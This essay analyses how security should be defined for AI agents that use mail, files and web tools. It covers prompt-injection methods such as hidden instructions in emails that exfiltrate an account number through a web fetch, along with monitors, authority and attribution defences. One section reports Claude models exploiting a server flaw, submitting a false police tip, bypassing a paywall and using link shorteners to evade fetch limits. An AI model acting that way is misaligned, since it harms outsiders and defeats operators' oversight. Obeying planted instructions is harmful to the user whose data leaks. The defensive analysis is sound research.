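# Defining security for AI agents that act through tools, files and web access

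## How an AI agent acts and what a security policy is

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. The model reads text and proposes an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. People use agents to answer mail, search the web, write programs and carry out tasks on online services. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Its working description is a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for its user.

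Computer security had terms for who may do what to which information long before AI agents existed. Engineers developed them for programs whose authors had fixed their behaviour in advance, and for people who log in under their own names. An agent fits neither description. It uses one person's mail account and files to follow a sentence or two of English instructions, while reading text that strangers wrote. Researchers still disagree about what it would mean for such a system to be secure.

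### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools with descriptions, some facts about the machine and, at the end, the user's request. Each message in the prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The software converts the prompt into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model works on, and the model produces new tokens in reply. These form either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to outside software with its arguments, such as a request to run a particular command or send a message to a particular address.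 If the model produces a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

The model only outputs text and never accesses files or a network directly. The surrounding software acts on some of that text, which is why the Frontier Model Forum calls this software a natural control point. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so a web page read at the third step is still in the prompt at the thirtieth. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version only when it nears the limit of what the model can take in at once.

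Suppose Alice has an assistant of this kind with four tools that let it read her mail, send mail from her address, read her files and fetch web pages. Alice is its principal, the person it acts for. She types a request for it to answer Dana's question about the hall.

The prompt now holds the operator's instructions, the descriptions of the four tools and Alice's sentence. The model proposes a call to read mail from Dana. The software runs it and appends a message in which Dana asks how much deposit Alice paid for the party and whether the hall seats sixty. The model then proposes reading the file where Alice keeps the booking. The file contains the deposit, the hall's web address and the number of the bank account she paid from. A third call fetches the hall's web page, which lists the capacity as eighty. A fourth sends Dana a two-line reply. The model then proposes no more calls and writes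 a line telling Alice that Dana has her answer.

Alice wrote one sentence of this text. Dana and whoever maintains the hall's website also wrote parts of it. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than the principal or the system's operator could have written, including mail and web pages. By the fourth call, the prompt contained both untrusted content and Alice's account number, and the model had a tool that could send mail to any address.

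### Instructions and data in one stream

Well-built software keeps commands separate from the data they act on, and much of the history of computer security consists of failures to do so. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. A new standard in the 1980s stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the visitor's text to the database so that it can never be interpreted as an instruction.

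Language models have no equivalent of this fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model does not distinguish internally between data and instructions. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence asking for approval, the model receives the system's request and the candidate's as parts of one text. Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, or mark the data as data, which makes attacks harder. David C regards all such measures as attempts to add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make, and thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix the problem as thoroughly as SQL injection.

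Prompt injection is text in content the agent reads that the model follows as if the principal had written it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a small example in which a user, again called Alice, asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary, none of which requires contact with the outside world. But the agent can also fetch web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's server that includes the account number. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker learns the number from the request. The attack requires no stolen password and no fault in the fetch tool. Similar emails are already in circulation. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had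 found phishing messages designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents need to take direction from what they read, so the model can't simply ignore every instruction that Alice did not type. A tool's documentation, for example, is meant to change how an agent behaves. An agent asked to summarise a reported software fault may discover that the fault depends on another one, and sensibly summarise both. Alice's assistant opened the booking file only because Dana's email asked about a deposit. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an injection by where the text that triggered the change came from and how far the change goes. That seems right, but it is hard to implement in software, because present agents cannot reliably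 establish the source of an instruction once it is in the prompt.

### Policy and mechanism

The classical account of what security protects is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sorts violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it and unauthorised denial of its use. The corresponding goals are now called confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies them to agents. Confidentiality is lost if Alice's account number reaches a stranger, integrity if a rival venue's web page gets the assistant to misreport the hall's capacity to Dana, and availability if the assistant ties up her computer with endless fetches.

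All three categories depend on the word "unauthorised", which Saltzer and Schroeder explain as contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information. On a shared computer of their day, an owner could express that desire as a list of users allowed to open a file, whereas Alice has expressed hers as a request to answer Dana's question about the hall. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that security is a negative requirement. A secure system prevents all unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, its designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

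A security policy specifies which actions a system may take, in which order, and what information may go where. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) formally defines a policy as a yes-or-no test P on sets of runs, where a run is one complete history of a system's steps. The system satisfies the policy when P(Σ) is true, where Σ is the set of all runs the system could produce. In the simplest case, the test examines each run by itself, so the policy amounts to a set of permitted runs that must include every run in Σ.

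One of Schneider's example policies forbids sending a message after reading a file. To apply it, a mechanism needs to remember only whether a file read has happened. The policy would stop Alice's assistant from mailing her account number to a stranger once it had opened the booking file, but it would also block the reply to Dana, which needed the deposit from that same file. It would still permit a web fetch with the account number in the address, because a fetch is not a send. A precise policy can therefore block legitimate work and still allow a leak. Other policies cannot be expressed as a set of permitted runs. Noninterference, for example, requires that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret inputs, which is a relation between runs.

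A policy has no effect until a mechanism enforces it. For agents, the central mechanism is the monitor, trusted software that checks every tool call and allows or denies it. The idea goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The report's "reference monitor" checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The system must invoke this mechanism every time, and the mechanism must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse and test completely. One commercial operating system of the period failed on size alone, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to check in full. The US government's catalogue of security controls still sets the same three requirements (CSF Tools, *AC-25*).

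By that standard, a language model is poorly suited to guarding itself, because it has billions of parameters and its answers can vary from one query to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a probabilistic monitor correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Dongol therefore puts the monitor outside the model, as a separate program that keeps track of what has happened so far. In the case of the email summary, the monitor withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still propose the fetch, but the monitor denies it and the attacker receives nothing. Even a flawless monitor enforces only the policy it is given. With the rule against sending after a file read, it would still allow the web fetch.

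Complete mediation, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protection mechanisms, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. This is awkward to apply to agents built from parts by different makers. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the tool that Codex supplies for running commands. Tools that users add from outside servers have to enforce their own safeguards. Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Agents make this difficult in a new way, because a request to send mail always comes from the model, whether Alice or a web page prompted it. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed.

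Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. For the errand about the hall, that would mean access to one message, one file and one web page, and the ability to send one reply to one address. No one could have listed these permissions when Alice typed her request, because the need for the file and the page became clear only from Dana's email. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast such an agent with a phone app, which has a fixed purpose and a developer who can declare its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent's task may be defined only by the user's request, which can change from one minute to the next.

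### Permission and authority

An agent's permissions are what the system technically lets it do, while its authority is what the principal has entitled it to do, which may be much less. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can construct a valid order to a stockbroker, although the limits on its authority prohibit it from placing one. Similarly, Alice asked her assistant to reply to Dana, but its mail tool accepts any recipient. The assistant therefore has permission to email her accountant, but not the authority to do so.

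Traditional systems try to close this gap by writing the authority down as permissions, which is much harder when the authority is given in ordinary language. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) starts from the legal notion of agency, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. It notes that language-model agents receive their authority through instructions that are inherently ambiguous. Most people would say that Alice's request entitled the assistant to open her booking file. It is less clear whether the request entitled it to tell Dana what Alice had paid. Dana did ask, but Alice may not have remembered that when she typed the request.

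Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. For example, the assistant might forward the booking to the caterer because Alice asked it to, or because a line in a stranger's email prompted it. The tool call can be identical in both cases, and a monitor that sees only the call then cannot tell them apart.

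Defining security for Alice's assistant therefore requires deciding which combinations of actions a policy must cover. Each of the four tools is ordinary by itself, but the problem in the email case arose because the assistant read a stranger's text while it held a secret and could communicate externally. With four tools, there are 4,096 possible sequences of six calls, even before counting the addresses, files and pages that could be passed as arguments.

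Alice will tire of confirming every message and may tell the assistant to stop asking before it emails Dana. This is a standing approval, consent given once and meant to cover later actions. It is not obvious whether it extends to a message with the booking file attached, or to one prompted by text on a web page.

It is also unclear whether securing an agent is as open-ended a problem as securing arbitrary programs. Alice's assistant can take only four kinds of action, but Codex can run commands on its user's machine, and an agent that writes and runs a program can do whatever the program can. Many questions about the behaviour of programs are undecidable, meaning no single procedure answers them correctly in every case. A monitor at the tool calls might avoid this difficulty because it has to check only one call at a time, or the difficulty might return when the call is a request to run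 a program.

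## What counts as a violation: attack, harm or exceeding authority

An AI agent can be considered insecure because an attacker changed what it did, because it caused harm, or because it did something its principal had not authorised. Suppose Alice's account number turns up in a stranger's inbox. Under the first definition, an investigator might look for whoever planted an instruction in her mail. Under the second, the investigator might work out how the leak harmed her, and under the third, check whether she had authorised her assistant to send the number to anyone. The email attack that Dongol describes meets all three definitions, so it is easy to miss that they differ.

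### Three notions and how they come apart

An attack requires someone other than the principal or the operator to supply content meant to steer the agent, and it succeeds if the agent acts differently as a result. Suppose Alice makes a request q, and the agent reads untrusted content u, such as an email containing the attacker's text. Let u′ be the same content without that text. The attack succeeded if the agent's sequence of tool calls, A(q, u), differs from the sequence it would have made otherwise, A(q, u′). Because a model's answers vary, a tester has to run both versions many times and compare how often each tool call occurs.

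The agent caused harm if its actions left someone worse off than if it had done nothing. Anyone using this definition has to decide whether to count strangers' losses as well as Alice's, and whether to count losses that nearly happened.

The agent exceeded its authority if it made at least one tool call outside G(q), the set of calls that Alice entitled it to make through her request and anything else she has told it. We can apply this test without imagining another run or waiting for the consequences, but we need to know G(q), which Alice has never written down.

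An assistant can exceed its authority without an attack or any harm. Suppose the assistant can also archive mail, and Alice asks it for a list of the messages from the hall. It lists them and then archives them. There was no attack, because no one prompted it to archive them, and no harm, because she can still find every message with a search. But the assistant exceeded its authority, because she only asked for a list.

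Some months later Alice tells the agent to pay her savings into a friend's restaurant. She names the amount and confirms it. The restaurant closes in the spring and she loses everything. The payment harmed her even though she had authorised every part of it.

An attack can succeed without causing harm or making the assistant exceed its authority. Suppose a caterer offers Alice Thursday or Friday, and she lets her assistant choose. The caterer's message contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to choose Friday, and the assistant does so, though it would otherwise have chosen Thursday. Alice was hoping for Friday, so she has lost nothing, and the assistant stayed within what she allowed, but an outsider has steered it. Most engineers would still want to fix the assistant, since the next hidden instruction may be worse. If it would have chosen Friday anyway, then A(q, u) = A(q, u′) and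 no attack succeeded in the sense above, even if the model was following the hidden instruction.

### What official and industry bodies count

Google's published description of agent risks covers attack, harm and exceeding authority. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) name two main risks. Rogue actions are "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating" behaviour by an agent, and sensitive data disclosure is the unauthorised revelation of private information. Prompt injection is a key cause of rogue actions, but the paper also describes causes that involve no attacker. For example, an agent asked to email Mike about a project might pick the wrong Mike and send him sensitive information, or it might misunderstand the function of a form on a complicated website and submit data by accident.

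Any one of the three adjectives is enough to make an action rogue, so Alice's payment to the restaurant would count simply for being harmful. The company's engineers can't have meant that. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for people who run agents, defines a rogue action more narrowly, as an operation that does not align with the user's intent, whether because of the model's own error or an injection. This definition excludes the restaurant payment but still covers the archived mail. Intent is still not quite the same as authority, since Alice may intend something she has no right to order, and she may have authorised steps she never thought about, such as opening the booking file.

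The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 covers attacks on agents by malicious actors and accidental harm to users from misaligned actions, but not the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The brief defines a misaligned action as a consequential action outside the intended scope of the agent's deployment. The cause may be an injection, a misaligned instruction or errors that compound over many steps. This definition is close to exceeding authority, except that the scope is set by whoever deployed the agent, who may not be Alice. The detailed part of the brief covers only prompt injection, the gradual corruption of an agent's memory and compromised tools, all of which need an attacker. The Forum expects measures against these attacks to help against accidents too, and lists reliability tests without adversarial input as future work.

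OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, comes closest to defining a violation purely as exceeding authority. It starts from the principle that a valid credential does not establish which actions the organisation has authorised. In the guide's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep the invoices moving. Even if the vendor and the amount are acceptable, the renewal is outside the agent's task because it commits the company to a contract. No one attacked the agent, and the company might even welcome the renewal. OpenAI treats harm separately as "blast radius", the damage that remains possible after the controls have been applied.

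The guide also refers readers to the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, and to the "excessive agency" entry in OWASP's 2025 list for language models. Excessive agency means that an agent is able to do too much, which is a fault even without an attacker. OpenAI's own table of failures pairs it with tool misuse, for cases where approved capabilities combine to produce an unintended business effect. The table also lists prompt injection, stolen authority and runaway execution that disrupts services or creates costs. It is a useful checklist for testers, but it doesn't provide a single rule for deciding whether a violation has occurred.

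The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used different notions of a security violation in different documents. Staff at its AI centre had already studied agent hijacking, in which planted instructions take over an agent, when the centre asked the public for evidence in January. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes risks from adversarial attacks, such as injections and poisoned training data, and from models with deliberately planted backdoors. It also covers uncompromised models whose behaviour may threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, for instance because they pursue misaligned objectives. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel threats, and that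 established security principles still apply but need adapting.

NIST's most recent documents address attacks and authority separately, whereas its January request covered them together. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and the corresponding mitigations, organised partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft is open for comment until December 18. A separate series covers agent identity, authentication and authorisation, and its second instalment is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

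A third document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), covers agents that go wrong with no attacker. It is joint guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and it uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean advanced AI. The guidance defines an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so an injection cannot be the primary cause of a control incident. The definition in effect covers the cases that an attack-based definition leaves out.

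The existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information without lawful authority, as well as violations of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. In a cybersecurity incident the information or system is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another organisation's computer without being told to.

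*An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Willison, 2025) quotes a rule that leaves less room for judgement than any of these bodies do. Under the rule, which comes from a paper on design patterns for agents, any untrusted input an agent has taken in must be unable to trigger a consequential action. Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, finds Google's approach less strident than this rule, and objects that some of Google's questions to developers wrongly imply a clean separation between trusted and untrusted text.

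### Anthropic's report of October 2026

A set of incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a good test of these definitions because no attacker was involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of action on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so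 outsiders cannot tell how common they are. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was tasked with inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it landed on a police tip form about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It submitted an invented tip about having seen someone near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip ended up as spam and no one investigated it, though the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

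The dashboard normally charges a fee for aggregate vote counts from Georgia, although the counts are public. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude requested a token and used it to query the dashboard. Claude did not access or change any voter registration records.

Applied to these two incidents, the definitions give the following results.

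| Definition | False tip to the police | Vote counts behind a fee |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on an agentic system (NIST, November draft) | No, there was no attacker | No, there was no attacker |
| Untrusted input triggers a consequential action (rule quoted by Willison) | Yes, the web page led to the submission | Yes, if the query counts as consequential |
| Rogue action (Díaz and colleagues) | Yes, as an unintended action | Yes, as an unintended action |
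| Attack, or accidental harm to users (Frontier Model Forum) | Doubtful, since any harm fell on outsiders | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Action outside the authorised task (OpenAI) | Unclear, since the instructions did not rule out forms | Yes, no human authorised it |
| Uncompromised model threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity (NIST, January request) | Arguably, as false information among real tips | Arguably, as access without the required payment |
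| Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Only if it was significant and broke an implicit policy | Only if it was significant and broke a policy of Anthropic's own |

The strict rule that Willison quotes is meant to stop attackers, but it applies to untrusted input regardless of anyone's intentions. It therefore covers the police department's page, which was untrusted content with a form that prompted the agent to act. A system that obeyed the rule would not have sent the tip, but it also could not have carried out its assigned task, which was to perform tasks suggested by whatever page came up.

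The authority notion has trouble with the tip for a different reason. The submission was authorised if G(q) contains everything the instructions did not prohibit, but plainly not if it contains only what Anthropic's staff would have agreed to if asked. The second reading is more sensible, and the reference to "implicit" policies in the agencies' guidance suggests that they share it. But it makes the limit of the agent's authority depend on the judgment of people who had not thought about police tip lines when they wrote the instructions.

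Harm is no easier to apply as a test. A spam tip that no detective read did almost no damage, but it might have sent an investigation after an innocent person if someone had believed it. The incident is serious only if risked harm counts. The guidance on control incidents handles such cases with the word "significant" and a separate category for near-misses, and leaves the scoring of severity to future work.

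The Georgia case raises the question of whose authority matters. If a member of Anthropic's staff had told Claude to get the vote counts without paying, Claude would have stayed within its principal's instructions, but the principal had no right to give away data that the state sells. Saltzer and Schroeder tied "unauthorised" to the wishes of whoever controls the information, which here is the state. Alice's assistant works on her own mail and files, so its principal is usually also the person who controls the information. Once it fetches web pages, the two can differ. Under a definition that considers only the principal's authority, taking someone else's data on Alice's instructions would not count as a violation.

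Anthropic's two other categories are clearer. Running commands through a flaw in someone's server is, for the server's owner, a cybersecurity incident in which Claude is the intruder. An attack-based definition of agent security covers only attacks on the agent, so it misses this case. The use of link-shortening services shows a gap between permission and authority inside Anthropic's own system. The agent technically had permission to reach the pages, because the fetch tool could open them through shortened links, but the tool's limits showed that the operator did not intend the agent to visit them. This counts as a breach even if no outsider was harmed.

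### The case for a narrow definition and for a broad one

The best reason to require an attacker is that engineers can then test for security. They specify what the adversary can write and what the adversary wants, let a skilled team try, and count the successes. Many of these tests don't require knowing exactly what Alice meant, because no honest reading of her request includes sending her account number to a stranger's server. Engineers can also hope for a guarantee against attacks that no one has tried yet, by ensuring that untrusted input cannot trigger a consequential action, however clever the input is.

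It also makes sense to measure accidents and attacks separately. If the assistant accidentally picks the wrong Mike in one request out of a thousand, Alice runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each time she asks. An attacker can instead search for the case that fails, as with the monitor that is right 99% of the time.

A definition that counts every unwanted action as a violation makes "secure" mean little more than "works properly". An assistant that books the wrong day or writes a tactless reply would have suffered a security failure. The security team would then be responsible for all of the agent's judgement, most of which it has no special ability to improve.

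The argument for a broad definition starts from the principal's loss. If an assistant sends Alice's account number to a stranger, the number is equally exposed whether the assistant followed a hidden instruction or misread an address. A thief is more likely to use the number than an accidental recipient is, but in either case Alice can no longer treat it as private. The protection is often the same too. A monitor that blocks mail to unfamiliar addresses stops both messages, regardless of why the model proposed them. For this sort of reason, OpenAI advises companies to make their controls hold when agents are mistaken or misaligned.

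A narrow definition can also be hard to apply after the fact. If forwarding the booking to the caterer is a security failure only when a stranger's text prompted it, Alice has to find out why the model forwarded it before she can tell whether a security failure occurred. Older computer security did not generally require this. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, for example, includes a violation of acceptable-use policy, which an employee can commit without anyone else's involvement.

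Exceeding authority seems the best basis for a definition, and adversarial testing is one way to check whether an agent meets it. That definition covers the stolen account number and the archived mail, and it excludes the restaurant, where no security mechanism should have interfered. It also needs to include the rights of outsiders, or it will miss the Georgia case. Harm is more useful for deciding which violations deserve attention first.

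A simple version of this definition still misses one kind of attack. Suppose Alice tells the assistant to choose any caterer for less than £500, and a hidden line on one caterer's website gets it to choose that firm, which charges £499 and serves terrible food. The booking was within G(q) because Alice had left the choice open, but she had left it to her assistant, and the caterer made it instead. A list of permitted tool calls cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because the booking looks the same whichever of them made the choice.

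## Defining security by the context of the action

A monitor needs information about where the choice of the £499 caterer came from to judge the booking. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) generalise this point in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*. They argue that no action is secure or insecure by itself, and that security is a relation between an action and the context in which the agent takes it.

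Siu and colleagues draw their evidence from AgentDojo and WASP, two test suites that measure how often agents carry out planted instructions. One author went through all 45 planted tasks and found a situation for each in which an ordinary user might ask for the same thing. In AgentDojo, for example, an attacker wants the agent to send the user's passport and bank details to an outside address, but a user who has hired an agency to apply for a visa might want the same. Some of the situations are less convincing. One task moves $30,000 in instalments of less than $10,000 each, which Siu and colleagues explain as a down payment that has to stay under daily transfer limits, though a bank might still find the transfers suspicious.

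The exercise shows that an action can have an innocent explanation, but not how common that explanation is. People rarely have a good reason to forward a login code to an outsider, so a monitor would be right to treat the request as suspicious. But that suspicion is based on probability, and the monitor can't determine from the text of the action whether a particular request is innocent.

### Four properties of an action in context

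The formal definition comes from the framework that the same group published in March. It treats the context of an action as a tuple, an ordered list, of six items:

C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, R)

Here p is the user's request, Tr is the history of the agent's actions and their results, M is its memory, and E is the current state of its environment, such as which files exist. S is the set of authenticated sources, which may give the agent commands. R, the permission graph, lists the source and destination pairs between which information may flow. For Alice's assistant, S would contain Alice, and R might allow information to flow from her booking file to Dana.

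An action is secure in its context if it has four properties at once:

- **Task alignment:** the agent is pursuing an objective that it may pursue and that someone entitled to do so has set.
- **Action alignment:** this particular action serves the objective.
- **Source authorization:** the agent is acting on commands from authenticated sources only.
- **Data isolation:** every piece of information in the action may go from its source to its destination.

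The group's example is the command "Delete file with ID '13'". If the file's owner types it, all four properties hold, because the owner is an authenticated source, deleting the file is the authorised task, the tool call does just that, and no information goes anywhere it shouldn't. If the agent finds the same words in a document it is reading for some other purpose and obeys them, the tool call is identical. But source authorization fails because a document is not an authorised source of commands, and task alignment fails because nobody with the right to set the agent's goals told it to delete anything.

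According to Siu and colleagues, action alignment holds even in the second case, because they measure it against the goal the agent is currently pursuing, and the deletion serves that goal. Passing this test is no evidence of security, since the goal itself was unauthorised. In the March framework they measured action alignment against the user's original request, so the same deletion would have failed. This difference affects whether the definition works.

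### Five oracles

Applying the definition requires determining what Alice wanted, whether an action serves that goal, and which text prompted the action. The March framework uses five oracle functions for this. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that always answers one kind of question correctly, without any specification of how it does so.

| Oracle | Input | Output | For the reply to Dana about the hall |
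|---|---|---|---|
| H_p | The request | The objective, o | Answer Dana's question |
| H_Tr | The history and o | 1 if the history serves o, otherwise 0 | 1, since the email, the file and the web page all helped |
| H_a | The next action, the history and o | 1 if the action serves o, otherwise 0 | 1, if telling Dana the deposit is part of answering her |
| I, instruction attribution | The action, the model, its memory, the request and the history | The inputs that acted as instructions | Alice's request, and arguably Dana's email |
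| L, source attribution | Any input | Where it came from | Alice, Dana, the booking file or the hall's website |

A sceptic might reply that this only moves the difficulty, since anyone can make a definition exact by assuming a device that gives the right answer. H_p and H_a have to determine from one sentence of English whether Alice wanted Dana to know the deposit, which is again the question of her authority. Instruction attribution is a worse problem, because nobody can yet tell which sentence in a prompt acted as the instruction. The group concedes that this is an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and that influence comes in degrees, whereas I has to return a definite list.

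Siu and colleagues answer that an ideal shows what defences must approximate. For example, a filter that scans incoming text for suspicious phrases doesn't check which text caused a tool call, so improving its list of phrases brings it no closer to I. When they sorted existing defences by the oracle or property each one approximates, they found few that addressed data isolation. They add that operators don't need perfect tracking. Operators can focus on the property that matters most to them, and can flag a doubtful action without blocking it.

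That is a reasonable defence of a specification. The definition of noninterference also doesn't specify how to check it. But an ideal is only useful to engineers if they can tell whether they are getting closer to it, and there is now some evidence on this for instruction attribution.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates what caused a tool call by rerunning part of the agent's work. Asking the model why it made the call would take less computation, but a hijacked model can give a false but plausible reason. The second run uses the same history, but the software rewrites outside text to keep the facts and weaken anything that might direct the agent. If the second run proposes roughly the same call, the original goes ahead. Otherwise, the software treats the call as the result of an injection. Across four models and two test suites, no fixed attack succeeded, while task completion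 fell by about 3% and token use doubled. Attackers who knew the defence and could refine their text against it succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a lighter method. It removes one input at a time to measure how much each supports a sensitive action, and cleans up the text only when an untrusted passage supports the action more than the user's request does.

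Both methods measure influence, which doesn't quite match the definition. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to write to the hall's manager, whose address is on the hall's website. The website necessarily determines where the message goes, even though Alice chose the recipient. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 matched cases of this kind. In each, the authorised action stayed the same, but one value it needed, such as an account number, came either from the user or from a legitimate tool. They scored the actions using a measure reconstructed from the description of CausalArmor. In all 24 cases, the action looked more like an attack when the value came from the tool. On average, changing the source of the value shifted the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did.

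AttriGuard did no better on the matched cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet in live tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, it cut the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. An approximation of the definition can evidently stop many attacks while remaining poor at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Better causal measurement wouldn't fix this by itself, because someone still has to specify which influences Alice had allowed.

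### Whether a defence needs all four

Siu and colleagues argue that each of the four properties is necessary, and for each they give an example of a violation that checking the other three would not catch. A support agent looking into one user's failed login decides to change the password rules for the whole organisation, which is a new objective. A shopping agent with a weekly grocery budget orders a blender, a single action that does not serve its task. A legal research agent learns a witness's sealed name on Monday and repeats it on Friday to a lawyer on another team, which breaches data isolation.

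The example for source authorization comes from the March framework, and it exposes a fault there. A cooking assistant is ordering ingredients, and the recipe page tells it which of the user's payment cards to use. The framework classes this as a violation, since only the user may choose the card. But its formula calls an action secure if and only if all of these hold:

1. The objective o is permitted, and H_Tr = 1.
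2. H_a = 1.
3. For every source s of an instruction behind the action, either s is in S or H_a = 1.
4. For every source s of information in the action and every destination d, the pair (s, d) is in R.

The recipe page is not in S, but paying by card serves the task of buying dinner, so H_a = 1. This satisfies line 3 through its second half, and the formula classes the purchase as secure. Line 3 can never change the result, because any action with H_a = 1 satisfies it and any action with H_a = 0 has already failed line 2. Deleting the line would remove the need for I, the oracle that nobody can build.

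The exception exists for a good reason. If a user tells the assistant to follow a recipe from a website, and the recipe includes an instruction to bake at 350°F, the assistant should follow it. The July paper drops the exception and treats any command from an unauthorised source as a violation. Source authorization then flags both the payment card and Alice's caterer. But it also seems to flag the oven temperature, unless a recipe counts as information rather than a command, a distinction language models do not reliably make.

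A workable version would have to test whether the user had left this particular choice to this particular source. Alice left the hall's capacity to the hall's website, but the choice of caterer to her assistant. None of the five oracles returns that information. The same limit leads He and colleagues to exclude tasks such as "Complete the to-do list in this file", in which the user has handed the decision to whoever can edit the file.

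Even if a definition needs all four properties, a defence may not need four checks. An agent that serves one person, keeps no memory and can't send anything out has little opportunity to breach data isolation. One check can also stop an attack that violates several properties. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a help-desk agent reads a forged log entry saying that Bob is an administrator, adopts the goal of giving him access, grants it, and stores the false fact for later sessions. Each step violates a different property, and a check on any one of them would interrupt the sequence. Leaving a property unchecked makes the agent insecure only if an attack can violate that property alone, using the tools the agent has. A general-purpose assistant with mail, files and memory is probably exposed on all four.

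Experiments provide weaker support. The March framework cites AgentDojo results in which a prompt-injection detector cut successful attacks by 86% and a filter on the available tools cut them by 88%, while marking off untrusted text or repeating the user's request cut them by at most 28%. The framework attributes the gap to the first two defenses approximating action alignment more closely. But it also classes such detectors as attempts at source authorization, so the comparison is limited evidence about which property caused the reduction. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69% to 41.5%.

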